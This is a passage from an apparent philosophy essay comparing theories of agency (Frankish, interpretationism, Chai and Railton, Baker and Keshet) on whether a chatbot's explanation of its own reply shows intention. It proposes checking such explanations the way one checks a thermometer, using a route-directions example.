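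| Frankish | Not required | It is another move in the chat game, which may express a belief |
| Interpretationism | Not required, but it is part of the behaviour to explain | Some evidence, if it fits what the chatbot does elsewhere |
| Chai and Railton | Self-reflection belongs to more sophisticated agency and isn't required for simpler kinds | Little, unless the system has an accurate model of itself |

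Baker and Keshet set the strictest conditions for agency, and they also give the least weight to a chatbot's explanation of its reply. Both think that an agent must be able to take its actions as its own, but neither would accept a fluent explanation as proof that a chatbot can do this. So an investigator can't use the explanation to persuade them that the reply was intentional.

The answer can still be useful even if the chatbot isn't telling anyone anything. We can learn the temperature from a thermometer, which asserts nothing, because we have checked that its readings follow the temperature. We could check the chatbot similarly, by telling it about a shorter route through the park. If it switches to that route, and does the same for other journeys, its answer was a good guide to what its directions depend on, whether or not we call that its reason.
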